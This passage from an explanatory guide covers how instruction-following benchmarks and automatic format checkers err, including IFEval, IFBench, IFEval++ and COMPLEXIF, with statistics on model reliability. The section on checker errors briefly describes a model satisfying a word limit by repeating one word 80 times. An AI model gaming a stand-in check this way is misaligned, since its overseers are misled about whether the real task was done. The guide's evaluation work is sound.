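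Ren and colleagues found that their program agreed with human experts on 97% of 500 cases. This is a larger sample, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show which kind of error caused the disagreements in the other 3%.

### Which way checkers err

*CAPITU*'s checker mostly erred by rejecting good answers, and other rule-based checkers tend to do the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. Most of its figures for rule-based checkers come from mathematics, where a checker compares each answer with a reference answer. At least 99% of the answers that the mathematics checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers.

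The settings had a large effect. Given the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of them. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have handled.

These rates don't apply to format checks, because a word counter has no reference answer to match. But format checks can fail for the same reasons. A trailing space or a curly quotation mark can stop a required end phrase from matching, just as it can with a mathematical answer.

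The same review describes a mathematics checker that accepted answers that were off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more. Identifiers such as order numbers have to match exactly. If the shop used this checker to compare them, 48214 would pass for order 48213, and the ticket would go to the wrong order.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly reject too many answers, while rules that test a stand-in for the real goal tend to accept too many. If the shop only needs the summary to fit on the screen, a word limit tests that directly. But if the shop treats shortness as a sign of usefulness, the limit is a stand-in and wrongly accepts "lamp lamp lamp". Bonás and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model asked for an 80-word summary of a novel writes the Portuguese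 word for "summary" 80 times.

People also tend to blame the model for the checker's mistakes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the automatic checks for a set of software tasks, including 24 false negatives and two false positives. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. A tester who sees an unexpectedly low score should therefore read some of the rejected answers before looking for another model.

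### Faults in the prompt

Sometimes the answer and the checker are both fine, but the prompt's constraints are impossible, or nearly impossible, to meet together. This can easily happen when a program combines constraints at random. An essay could in principle have five paragraphs and no more than 20 words, but few models could write a sensible one.

To avoid such conflicts, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove illogical prompts and reword the rest, and then checked each prompt by hand. Some faults still got through. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, reviewed the benchmark and found four kinds:

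| Kind of fault | Example in IFEval |
|---|---|
| The function can't check the constraint | The prompt asks for at least four "#" characters, but the function only counts the letters a to z |
| The prompt contradicts the checker's settings | The prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, and the settings require fewer than six |
| Typing error | The prompt asks for six asterisks and shows seven |
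| The constraints conflict | The model must repeat a sentence that contains commas and avoid commas |

Few prompts had such faults, but the faults matter more as models improve. Five faulty prompts barely change the score of a model that fails 100 of the 541, but they would make up a quarter of the failures of a model that fails 20. A perfect score on a benchmark with faulty prompts may even be a bad sign, because a model that does exactly what a faulty prompt asks can fail the check.

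In VFF, conflicts increase with the number of constraints. People rated 100 of its prompts for conflict on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 1.0 with one constraint to 2.0 with three. Wang and colleagues consider these scores low, but they also note that some constraints conflict with the question and that training on such prompts can harm a model.

*CAPITU* uses 62 hand-picked combinations instead of random pairings. Even so, one of its prompts asks for exactly eight lines whose first letters spell "CÉU" ("sky"). Taken literally, this request is impossible to satisfy because the word has only three letters.

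The surest test of a prompt and its checker is to write a compliant answer by hand and run the checker on it. If a person can't write one, or the checker rejects it, the prompt or the checker needs correcting. The shop has already done this test with the compliant ticket, but it should repeat it with its longest and most complicated emails, since 20 words may be too few to summarise a complaint about several products.

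### Checkers written by models

A person can write one checker function for a ticket or 60 for a dataset, but not tens of thousands. Training sets that large require a language model to write the checkers and a way to separate the good ones from the bad.

*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called AutoIF. It starts with a small set of handwritten instructions, which a language model rewrites into many new ones. For each instruction, the model writes several checking functions and several test cases, which are sample answers with the verdict they should receive. A program then runs every function on every test case. It keeps a function if the code runs and gives the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases. It keeps a test case if more than half of the functions give the expected verdict on it.

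Next, the model receives only the code and describes in words what the code checks. Another model compares this description with the original instruction. If the two contradict each other, AutoIF discards the instruction. This can catch a function that works but checks the wrong thing, such as "at least 20 words" instead of "at most 20 words".

AutoIF then attaches the instructions to real user questions, which can create new conflicts. The paper's example is a request for a news article with a two-word limit. To filter these out, the model rates how well the question, instruction and answer fit together from 1 to 10, and AutoIF removes samples that score below 8. Only 26% to 34% of samples passed, depending on the model used.

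Applying all the filters to the training data raised Qwen2-7B's loose prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 44.4% to 46.6%. Removing only the comparison of functions and test cases lowered the score by 1.6 points, and removing only the translation back into words lowered it by 0.8.

However, a function that passes a majority of its test cases may still be wrong. It can fail almost half of them, and because the same model writes the functions and the test cases, both can contain the same error. For example, if the model treats a free-standing dash as a word, its functions will count the dash and its test cases will expect that count. The researchers found that requiring functions to pass a larger share of their test cases left less data but gave better results.

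Errors of this kind may be tolerable in training data, where thousands of other examples outweigh them, but they matter more in a test that decides which model a shop will use. Su and colleagues, whose system has a model write or call the checkers for each instruction, looked for the causes of its 18 false negatives. Four occurred because the model failed to produce a working checker and the system fell back on a judge model, which was wrong. In another, the model had added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction. Most of the others concerned meaning rather than format.

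A model can still save a programmer time. Dong and colleagues, who reviewed IFEval's faults, used GPT-5-mini to look for mistakes in new test prompts. They gave it the checking function's code so it could compare each prompt's instructions with what the function would measure. While they were refining the method, it flagged 898 of 900 prompts into which they had deliberately put errors. They designed it to flag too many prompts rather than too few, which makes sense if a false alarm only means discarding one prompt.

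The shop could similarly give a model the instruction and the checker, and ask it for answers that the checker would judge wrongly. It would then run the checker on each answer and have a person decide what the verdict should have been.

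## Testing how reliably a model keeps a format

To measure how often a small model keeps its format, a tester runs the checker on many answers and calculates the share that pass. This score depends partly on the choice of prompts, their wording and the settings the model ran with.

### Building the test

The shop with the support tickets could start with 200 real customer emails. The sample should include awkward ones, such as emails with no order number or two of them. These may show that the instruction itself is incomplete, because nobody has decided what `order_id` should contain when the customer doesn't give a number.

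The shop should set the test emails aside before anyone writes the instruction. If a programmer keeps rewording the instruction until those 200 emails give good tickets, the score on them will be higher than the score on next week's emails.

The test should use the same model file, number of bits per parameter, temperature and output length limit that the shop will use. One unsuitable setting can ruin a test. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,245 conversations in which the user adds format constraints along the way. When they ran Qwen3.5 9B at temperature 0 with its reasoning mode on, it repeated itself until it reached the output limit in 907 of the conversations (73%). With the settings its developer recommends, this happened in 2%.

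An empty or cut-off answer should count as a failure, as it did in that study, because the shop's software can't use it. The tester should also count these answers separately, because a higher output limit may fix them but won't fix a summary that is too long.

### Two scores from the same answers

Prompt-level accuracy and instruction-level accuracy can differ widely. In this invented example, the shop checks five tickets for four constraints each:

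| Ticket | Exactly three keys | Summary of at most 20 words | Permitted priority | Integer order number | Whole ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | Met | Met | Pass |
| B | Met | Broken | Met | Met | Fail |
| C | Met | Met | Met | Met | Pass |
| D | Met | Met | Met | Broken | Fail |
| E | Met | Broken | Met | Met | Fail |

The model met 17 of the 20 constraints, so its instruction-level accuracy is 85%. Only two of the five tickets passed, so its prompt-level accuracy is 40%. If all three faults had been in ticket B, the instruction-level accuracy would still be 85%, but the prompt-level accuracy would be 80%.

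The shop should judge the model by its prompt-level accuracy, because strict software can't use a ticket with even one fault. The counts for each constraint show what to fix. The shop's checker stops as soon as it finds that an answer isn't valid JSON, so the tester should count all four constraints as broken for that answer. Otherwise, an unreadable answer would appear to have met three of them.

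Prompt-level accuracy also falls as the number of constraints rises. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 14 models met all the constraints in 33% of the conversations with one constraint, 21% of those with two and 13% of those with three. The share of individual constraints met did not fall, staying between 33% and 40%. Prompt-level scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare if one has more constraints per prompt.

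### Sampling error

A different set of 541 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on IFEval's 541 prompts, this gives 3.4 percentage points either way, so the model's true rate on such prompts is probably between 76.6% and 83.4%. The table shows the margin for other numbers of prompts:

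| Number of prompts | Margin at a score of 80% | Margin at a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 541 | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives a margin of zero. The rule of three works better in that case. If 200 tickets have no faults, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

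Running 100 prompts three times each leaves a wider margin of error than running 300 different prompts once. Answers to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so the repeat runs add less information than new prompts would.

To compare two models on the same prompts, the tester should count the prompts that only one of them passed. Suppose one model passes 433 of 541 prompts (80%) and another passes 449 (83%). The margin of error on this 16-prompt gap is roughly twice the square root of that count. If the count is 64, the margin is 16 and the gap is only just convincing. If the count is 124, the margin is 22 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

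These margins cover only the chance variation from drawing one set of prompts rather than another of the same kind. Changing the constraints or the wording can move a score much further.

### Constraints a model has not met before

IFEval has been public since 2023, and developers can train their models on its 25 types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark that tests models on 58 new constraints, each with a checking function. Each of its 300 prompts combines one or two of these constraints with an unpublished request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. People checked that each constraint suited its request. For example, a model may have to write every fourth word in French, mention a minimum number of people by name or use two statements for every question.

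Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the institute that led this research, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. The researchers also broke down the scores of an earlier version of the model, from before its final stage of training:

| Benchmark | Kind of constraint | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Visible formatting | 94.2 |
| IFEval | Letter case | 82.9 |
| IFEval | Keywords | 79.3 |
| IFEval | Length | 68.6 |
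| IFBench | Counting | 45.3 |
| IFBench | Format | 35.2 |
| IFBench | Sentences | 13.3 |
| IFBench | Words | 7.0 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they have learned its particular constraints rather than a general skill. Some direct evidence supports this. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, a large open model, reported building training data from IFEval's own constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a version of Tülu 3 8B on numbers outside the tested range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a version trained on the tested range, which suggests that a model can learn a constraint partly as a set of familiar numbers.

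But the new constraints are also harder. The researchers deliberately chose challenging ones, and large commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 too. Most people would find it harder to write every fourth word in French than to avoid commas. The two benchmarks aren't matched for difficulty, so nobody can tell how much of Tülu's 53.5-point drop comes from unfamiliar constraints and how much from harder ones. (Training on a wider range of constraints does raise IFBench scores, as a later section describes.)

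Newer small models still score low on IFBench. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B on it with reasoning turned off. The model scored 34.7% (strict) and 38.7% (loose) at prompt level, and 36.9% (strict) and 41.0% (loose) at instruction level. The benchmark has only 300 prompts, so the sampling error is large. Xu and colleagues put the margin at about 5.6 points for a score near 45%. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has almost four times as many parameters, scored 36.7% on the strict prompt-level measure. It passed only six more prompts than the 9B model (two points), too small a difference to show that the larger model is better.

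Whether overfitting matters depends on what the user needs. The shop wants JSON and a maximum word count, and IFEval includes both, so the shop benefits if a developer has trained a model on these instructions. A high IFEval score is much weaker evidence if the shop adds an unusual rule, such as naming the product within the first three words of the summary. The shop then has to run its own test of that rule.

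### The same requirement in different words

Benchmarks often word each constraint in only one way. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, measured how much the wording affects the score. Their test suite, WISE, has 100 short tasks, such as naming the largest planet, each with a required length of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. For each model, they changed only the sentence stating the length and kept the task, required length, checker and settings the same. In this matched design, any difference in score between two wordings comes from the wording or from chance.

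In one experiment, nine models answered every task three times under each of four wordings:

| Wording (N is the number of words) | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

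The first three wordings are all plain, positive requests, but the share of correct answers fell by 18.2 points (95% interval 15.1 to 21.3) when the sentence was longer and the number came at the end. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The sentence with "avoid" did only slightly worse than the positive sentence with the number at the end, which suggests that negative wording is not the main problem.

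The averages hide large differences between models. Moving the number to the end cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 80.7% to 35.7%, but it scored 83.0% with the "avoid" wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 60% with the number in either position. A tester therefore can't assume that the best wording for one model suits another.

Perhaps the models interpret some of the sentences differently. To test whether people do, Zhan and colleagues asked five annotators what the wordings in a related experiment required. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" means exactly N words, but eleven models scored 12.2 points lower with that wording than with the basic one.

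Wording can also change how models rank. "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth. This was the most disruptive of the five alternative wordings in that experiment, and few people would write such a sentence. Several models had almost equal scores, so some pairs would change order even if the wording stayed the same. When the researchers ran the basic wording in two separate experiments, 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) changed order. The mildest alternative reversed 7.4% of pairs, no more than repeating the basic wording did. The most disruptive wording reversed far more, so it did change the ranking.

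Looser constraints were less sensitive to wording. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six models scored 89.4% with a positive wording and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording. When an answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once, switching from positive to "avoid" wording cut the score from 77.4% to 44.3%, mostly because models left the word out. If the shop's ticket list has room for summaries of varying length, a range or a maximum is a safer requirement than an exact number.

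A smaller experiment covered JSON. An answer passed if the whole output was a JSON object with exactly the required keys. The "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6%, against 13.1% for the positive wording. GPT-4o mini accounts for practically all of this difference, with 7.0% for the positive wording and 55.0% for "avoid". DeepSeek Chat did worse with "avoid", and the other four models scored close to zero with most or all wordings. Nearly all the failures were outputs that a JSON parser couldn't read. The experiment confirms that wording can matter for JSON, but it gives no general reason to prefer "avoid".

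Zhan and colleagues tested commercial and open models through online services, and most of them are probably far larger than seven billion parameters. These effects may therefore be larger or smaller in small models. A weaker model's scores might vary more with wording, or they might be so low with every wording that they can't fall much further.

The shop can find out for its own model by writing the instruction in about five ways and testing each on 100 emails. It should then test the best-scoring version on 100 other emails, because the best of five scores is partly luck and will tend to be lower the second time.

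### Near-identical requests and reliable@k

Users also vary the request itself. One customer wants a summary of at most 20 words and another wants at most 25. Dong and colleagues, whose review of IFEval's faulty prompts appears in the previous section, extended the benchmark to test such small changes. The extended benchmark, IFEval++, has ten versions of each of the 541 prompts: the original and nine variations, three of each kind below.

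| Kind of variation | Example, starting from "a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words" |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same request in other words |
| Added distractor | The same request, plus a blank line between paragraphs |
| Changed constraint or task | A post of around 450 words |

A language model wrote the variations. Some add a distractor, which is an extra demand. The checker scores only the original constraints, so these variations measure whether the extra demand makes a model break them. For constraints with no number to change, such as JSON output, the researchers changed the task instead.

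The reliable@k score for a group of k related prompts is 1 if the model passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all groups, so reliable@10 is the share of the 541 groups in which the model passed all ten versions. Reliable@1 is ordinary prompt-level accuracy.

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of the groups. Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a twelfth as many parameters as a 7B model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rephrasing alone lowered the pass rate least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of the groups, compared with 88.7% for changed constraints or tasks and 86.5% for distractors.

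The researchers first noticed the problem in a pilot test of Qwen3-8B. They took 48 prompts with a word limit and replaced the limit with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, phrased as "at least", "at most" and "around", which gave 10,944 prompts. The model's score fluctuated sharply between neighbouring limits, such as "at most 600" and "at most 610", and the changes were largest for "around".

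However, each of those scores comes from only 48 answers. A model that passed 80% of the time at every limit would still show differences of about eight points between neighbouring limits by chance. The pilot therefore doesn't prove that Qwen3-8B handles a limit of 610 worse than one of 600, but it does show that a tiny change in a request can turn a pass into a failure, which is the practical problem for a user.

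### Results by model size

Dong and colleagues give detailed figures for two models in the seven-to-nine-billion class, with a smaller and a larger one for comparison:

| Model | Original prompts passed | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% |

Larger models were generally more reliable, but a model's generation and training also mattered. Qwen3-4B beat the older Qwen2.5-7B by almost 18 points on all ten versions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1%, slightly below Qwen3-8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. The Qwen3 models had an advantage because the researchers turned on reasoning wherever a model supported it.

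Accuracy on the original prompts was also an imperfect predictor of reliability. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten versions. Qwen3-14B was less accurate than Qwen3-32B on the original prompts but more reliable across the versions.

The system prompt, the text before the user's message that tells the model how to behave, also affected the results. Some system prompts that gave the model a persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and Qwen3-8B was much more sensitive to one of them than Llama 3.3 70B was. If the shop wants its model to act as "Sunny, the cheerful assistant", it should test the model with that persona in the system prompt.

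### Why failures cluster

A fall from 95.9% to 78.4% seems to mean that GPT-5 does much worse on the variations than on the original prompts. But any model that isn't perfect will pass ten prompts less often than one, even if all ten are equally easy. If each version failed independently of the others, a model that passes a share p of single prompts would pass all ten with probability p¹⁰:

| Model | Original prompts passed | All ten, if failures were independent | All ten, measured |
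|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 44% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

Every model had more perfect groups than independent failures would predict, and the weakest models exceeded the prediction by the largest factor. The prediction assumes that the variations are no harder than the originals. If they are harder, the predicted number of perfect groups would be even lower.

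The measured figures are higher because failures cluster on certain requests. Suppose a model answers ten versions of each of 100 requests and fails 200 of the 1,000 prompts, for an accuracy of 80%. If the failures are scattered at random, it will pass all ten versions of only about 11 requests. If all 200 fall on the same 20 requests, it will pass all ten versions of the other 80.

One reason for the clustering is that the ten versions of a request usually share the same type of constraint, and some types are much harder than others. Dong and colleagues broke the results down by type for six large models. The figures below are averages over those models:

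| Constraint | Single prompts passed | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| A title in double angle brackets | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| No commas | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| JSON output | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| Number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| Capital letters only | 79.7% | 38.7% |

The low figure for JSON is a concern for anyone who relies on structured output, although it is imprecise. Each model's result is a multiple of one seventeenth, so it was apparently calculated from only 17 groups. None of the six models is small, and small models may well do worse.

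The type of constraint doesn't account for all the clustering. If failures were independent, the models would have passed all ten versions of about 10% of the capital-letter requests, not 39%. The constraint is evidently harder to meet in some tasks than in others. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern among different constraints in one conversation. Every model they tested met all the constraints more often than it would have if failures were independent, by an average of 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. They concluded that some tasks make every constraint in them harder to meet.

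When failures cluster, most requests are less likely to fail than the average, and the shop may be able to trace many of its failures to a few kinds of email, such as long complaints about several products. But customers who write such emails will repeatedly get bad tickets, while the overall score still looks respectable.

Asking a model which requests it will fail works little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rate their confidence from 0 to 9 before answering, then measured how often a prompt that the model went on to follow had received a higher rating than one it failed. Guessing would score 0.50, and the two models scored 0.55 and 0.52. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.76, which is still far from dependable.

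### Repeating the same prompt

Another way to test reliability is to run an unchanged prompt several times, since one run may pass and the next may fail. The share of prompts that pass in all k runs is called pass^k. Dong and colleagues ran each original IFEval prompt ten times at a temperature of 1:

| Model | All ten runs of one prompt passed | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 34.8% |
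| Qwen3-4B | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.6% | 71.0% |

The column for repeated runs shows how much the result depends on chance, and the column for different versions shows how much it depends on the details of the request. For all four models, changing the request did more harm than chance, even though the test with different versions used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so leaves almost nothing to chance.

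A tester who only repeats prompts will therefore overestimate how reliable a model is. At a temperature of zero, repeating a prompt is almost pointless because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Variation between runs can also be useful, since software can generate several answers and keep one that passes the checker, as the section on run time describes.

In the shop's case, the instruction stays fixed and the emails vary. The closest equivalent to IFEval++ is to take 50 emails and write ten versions of each, with different wording, a different product or an extra question. The output format should stay the same across versions, though the priority and order number may change.

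### What to report

A single percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a model. This invented set of results shows what the shop could report instead:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tickets that meet every format constraint, checked strictly | 176 of 200 (88%, margin 4.5 points) |
| Main fault in each failed ticket | Summary too long: 13; text outside the object: 6; order number in quotation marks: 4; answer cut off: 1 |
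| Average and lowest score over five wordings of the instruction | 85% and 79% |
| Emails that pass in all ten versions | 31 of 50 (62%, margin 13 points) |
| Emails that pass in all ten runs of the same prompt | 38 of 50 (76%, margin 12 points) |
| Settings | Model file, bits per parameter, temperature, reasoning on or off, output limit, full text of the instruction |

The lowest score depends on which wordings the tester tried, so the report should list them and explain how the tester made them. It should also say how many there were, because a reliable@10 score will be lower than a reliable@4 score for the same model. When the shop compares two models, it should run both on every wording and note whether the same model scores higher each time.

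The margins on the ten-version and ten-run scores are wide because they depend on the number of emails, and there are only 50. The shop would generate 500 answers for each score, but the ten answers for each email count as a single pass or fail. Using 200 emails with five versions of each would take twice as many answers and roughly halve the margin.

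## How far small open models lag behind larger ones

In 2024, small open models were clearly worse than larger ones at following format instructions. The best of them have since almost caught up on the kinds of constraint IFEval tests, but most still trail on less familiar ones.

### The gap in 2024

Wang and colleagues' tests on VFF show how things stood. An answer passed only if it met every constraint in the prompt:

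| Model | One constraint | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.2% | 22.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.4% | 31.9% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 40.0% | 23.6% |

GPT-4-turbo, a large commercial model of the time, passed 35.3% of the prompts with three constraints. That is more than twice Llama 3 8B's share and almost four times Mistral-7B's.

The small models fell further behind, in relative terms, as the number of constraints increased. Llama 3 70B passed 9% more prompts than Llama 3 8B with one constraint and 49% more with three.

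Part of the drop in each row probably comes from conflicts between VFF's constraints, which increase with the number of constraints. If failures were independent, Llama 3 8B would have passed 22% of the prompts with three constraints, but it passed only 15.8%. The other two models in the table also did worse than independent failures would predict.

The same small models scored much closer to the large ones on InFoBench, a general test that breaks each instruction into yes-or-no requirements. Anyone who chooses a model by its general score could therefore underestimate its problems with format.

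### Scores in 2026

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares a wide range of newer models. It is the technical report on Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from a project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The Apertus developers ran the competing models themselves. All scores below are prompt-level strict accuracy in percent, with reasoning off. Multi-IF extends IFEval's prompts to three-turn conversations in several languages.

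| Model | IFEval | Multi-IF | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 75.0 | 66.5 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 90.2 | 87.8 | 41.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 82.8 | 70.5 | 28.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 86.7 | 81.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.3 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 88.0 | 86.6 | 45.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 87.1 | 83.7 | 35.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 87.8 | 83.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.9 | 89.7 | 50.3 |

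On IFEval, the larger Llama model leads the smaller one by 15 points. The lead is about 4 points for OLMo and Qwen3.5, and less than 1 for Apertus. This comparison slightly favors the newer small models, because the larger OLMo and Qwen models have only three to five times as many parameters as their small counterparts, while the larger Llama has almost nine times as many. But Apertus 1.5 8B also scores within about three points of Llama 3.3 70B, a difference that could be partly due to chance on 541 prompts.

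On IFBench, which uses less familiar constraints, the larger OLMo and Qwen models beat the smaller ones by 10 and 11 points. None of the small models passes more than 36% of the prompts, whereas Gemma 4 31B passes half. The Apertus pair is the exception, with the 8B model beating the 70B model by almost 10 points. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 8B model trained on twice as many additional tokens (4 trillion against 2 trillion) and went through an extra final stage of training.

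OLMo 3 7B scores 12 points lower on Multi-IF than on IFEval, while Qwen3.5 9B scores only 4 points lower. These drops probably come more from the added languages than from the extra turns, because OLMo 3 7B also scores 21 points lower on a general knowledge test in many languages than in English. A shop that receives emails in several languages should test the model in each language.

Two models of similar size can differ more than a small model and a larger one. In the same tests, EuroLLM 9B scored 66.0 on IFEval and 14.7 on IFBench, far below Apertus 1.5 8B on both.

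Scores from different reports are harder to compare. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models, reports an IFEval score of 64.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, 10 points lower than the Apertus report does, although both use prompt-level strict accuracy. Even within the Apertus report, the score for its own 8B model is 87.1 in the comparison above and 90.0 in a table that follows the model through its training. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between models.

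The IFBench scores are more reliable. Xu, Chen and colleagues, who created COMPLEXIF, also tested Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B on IFBench with reasoning off, and each score was within 1.3 points of the one in the table.

The leading commercial models also remain ahead on IFEval. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B failed three times as many of the original prompts as GPT-5 did. GPT-5 was released in 2025, so small models may be further behind the strongest models of late 2026.

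### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Small models now trail larger ones only slightly on IFEval but by more on IFBench, partly because differences in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%. Small models may also have learned only IFEval's own constraint types.

Counting passes per failure avoids this problem. On IFEval, Qwen3.5 9B passes 5.4 prompts for each one it fails, and Gemma 4 31B passes 10.0, or 1.9 times as many. On IFBench, the figures are 0.52 and 1.01, again a factor of 1.9. By this measure, Qwen3.5 9B is as far behind on familiar constraints as on unfamiliar ones. Apertus 1.5 8B lags less on familiar constraints, with factors of 1.5 on IFEval and 1.9 on IFBench.

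Better evidence comes from testing one model before and after extra training. Hong and colleagues compared several versions of Tülu 3 8B, again by prompt-level strict accuracy, and included two large commercial models of 2025:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before the later stages of its training | 68.3 | 22.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, as released | 78.2 | 23.1 |
| The early version, trained with VerIF | 84.5 | 23.5 |
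| The early version, trained with STAIF | 90.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.8 | 39.7 |

VerIF and STAIF both reward a model for meeting constraints. VerIF raised the IFEval score by 16 points but the IFBench score by only 1.4. The developers' own later training also raised IFEval much more than IFBench. IFEval scores alone would therefore overstate how much both versions improved at following formats in general.

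STAIF raised the two scores by 22 and 28 points and took the 8B model past both commercial models on IFBench. Hong and colleagues trained the model on about 31,000 instructions averaging 7.8 constraints each, which they describe as substantially different from those in IFBench. The result comes from a single training run, but a 28-point gain is too large to be chance, and it shows that an 8B model can learn to follow constraints more generally.

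Between versions 1.0 and 1.5 of Apertus, the 8B model gained 18.7 points on IFEval and 15.6 on IFBench, so most of its progress carried over to IFBench. The 70B model gained 22.7 points on IFEval but only 5.0 on IFBench. The developers used IFEval and Multi-IF, among other benchmarks, to guide their decisions during training, which tends to make those scores look better than the models' performance elsewhere.

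The share of small models' progress that is specific to IFEval therefore varies. It was nearly all of the gain for VerIF, and apparently little of it for STAIF and Apertus 1.5 8B. A reader can judge a new model by comparing its IFBench score with its predecessor's. If only the IFEval score has risen, the model has probably learned little that will help with an unusual format.

A small model that improves greatly on IFBench can still lag behind a large one on other tests. The STAIF version of Tülu 3 8B beat GPT-4.1 by almost 12 points on IFBench. On CFBench, a broader test of constraint following, it fully satisfied 35% of the instructions, while GPT-4.1 satisfied 61%.

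### Several constraints in one conversation

Small models do worst when several unfamiliar constraints apply at once. COMPLEXIF takes its constraints from IFBench and uses conversations with four to ten user turns. The model writes only the last answer, which must meet every constraint stated so far. To exclude impossible tasks, the researchers kept only those for which GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, both large commercial models, produced a compliant answer within eight attempts.

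| Model | One constraint | Two constraints | Three constraints | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | 11.6% | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 20.8% | 12.1% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |

Qwen3.5 9B passes about a third as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But unlike the small models of 2024, it doesn't fall further behind the larger Qwen model as constraints are added. With three constraints, the pass rates of both Qwen models and Claude Opus 4.6 are just under two fifths of their single-constraint rates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's is more than half. Extra constraints thus reduce most models' scores by a similar proportion, whatever their size, and the small model lags because it starts from a lower rate.

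Within this range of conversation lengths, Xu, Chen and colleagues found no decline as conversations grew longer. Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the last answer, so forgetting is not the main problem. The researchers caution that much longer conversations may differ, since accuracy fell over 50 turns on another benchmark.

The table exaggerates the gap to the commercial models, because those ran with reasoning on and the open models in the table ran with it off. In a separate experiment, the researchers turned reasoning on for the two Qwen models and used the settings their developer recommends:

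| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% | 37.6% |

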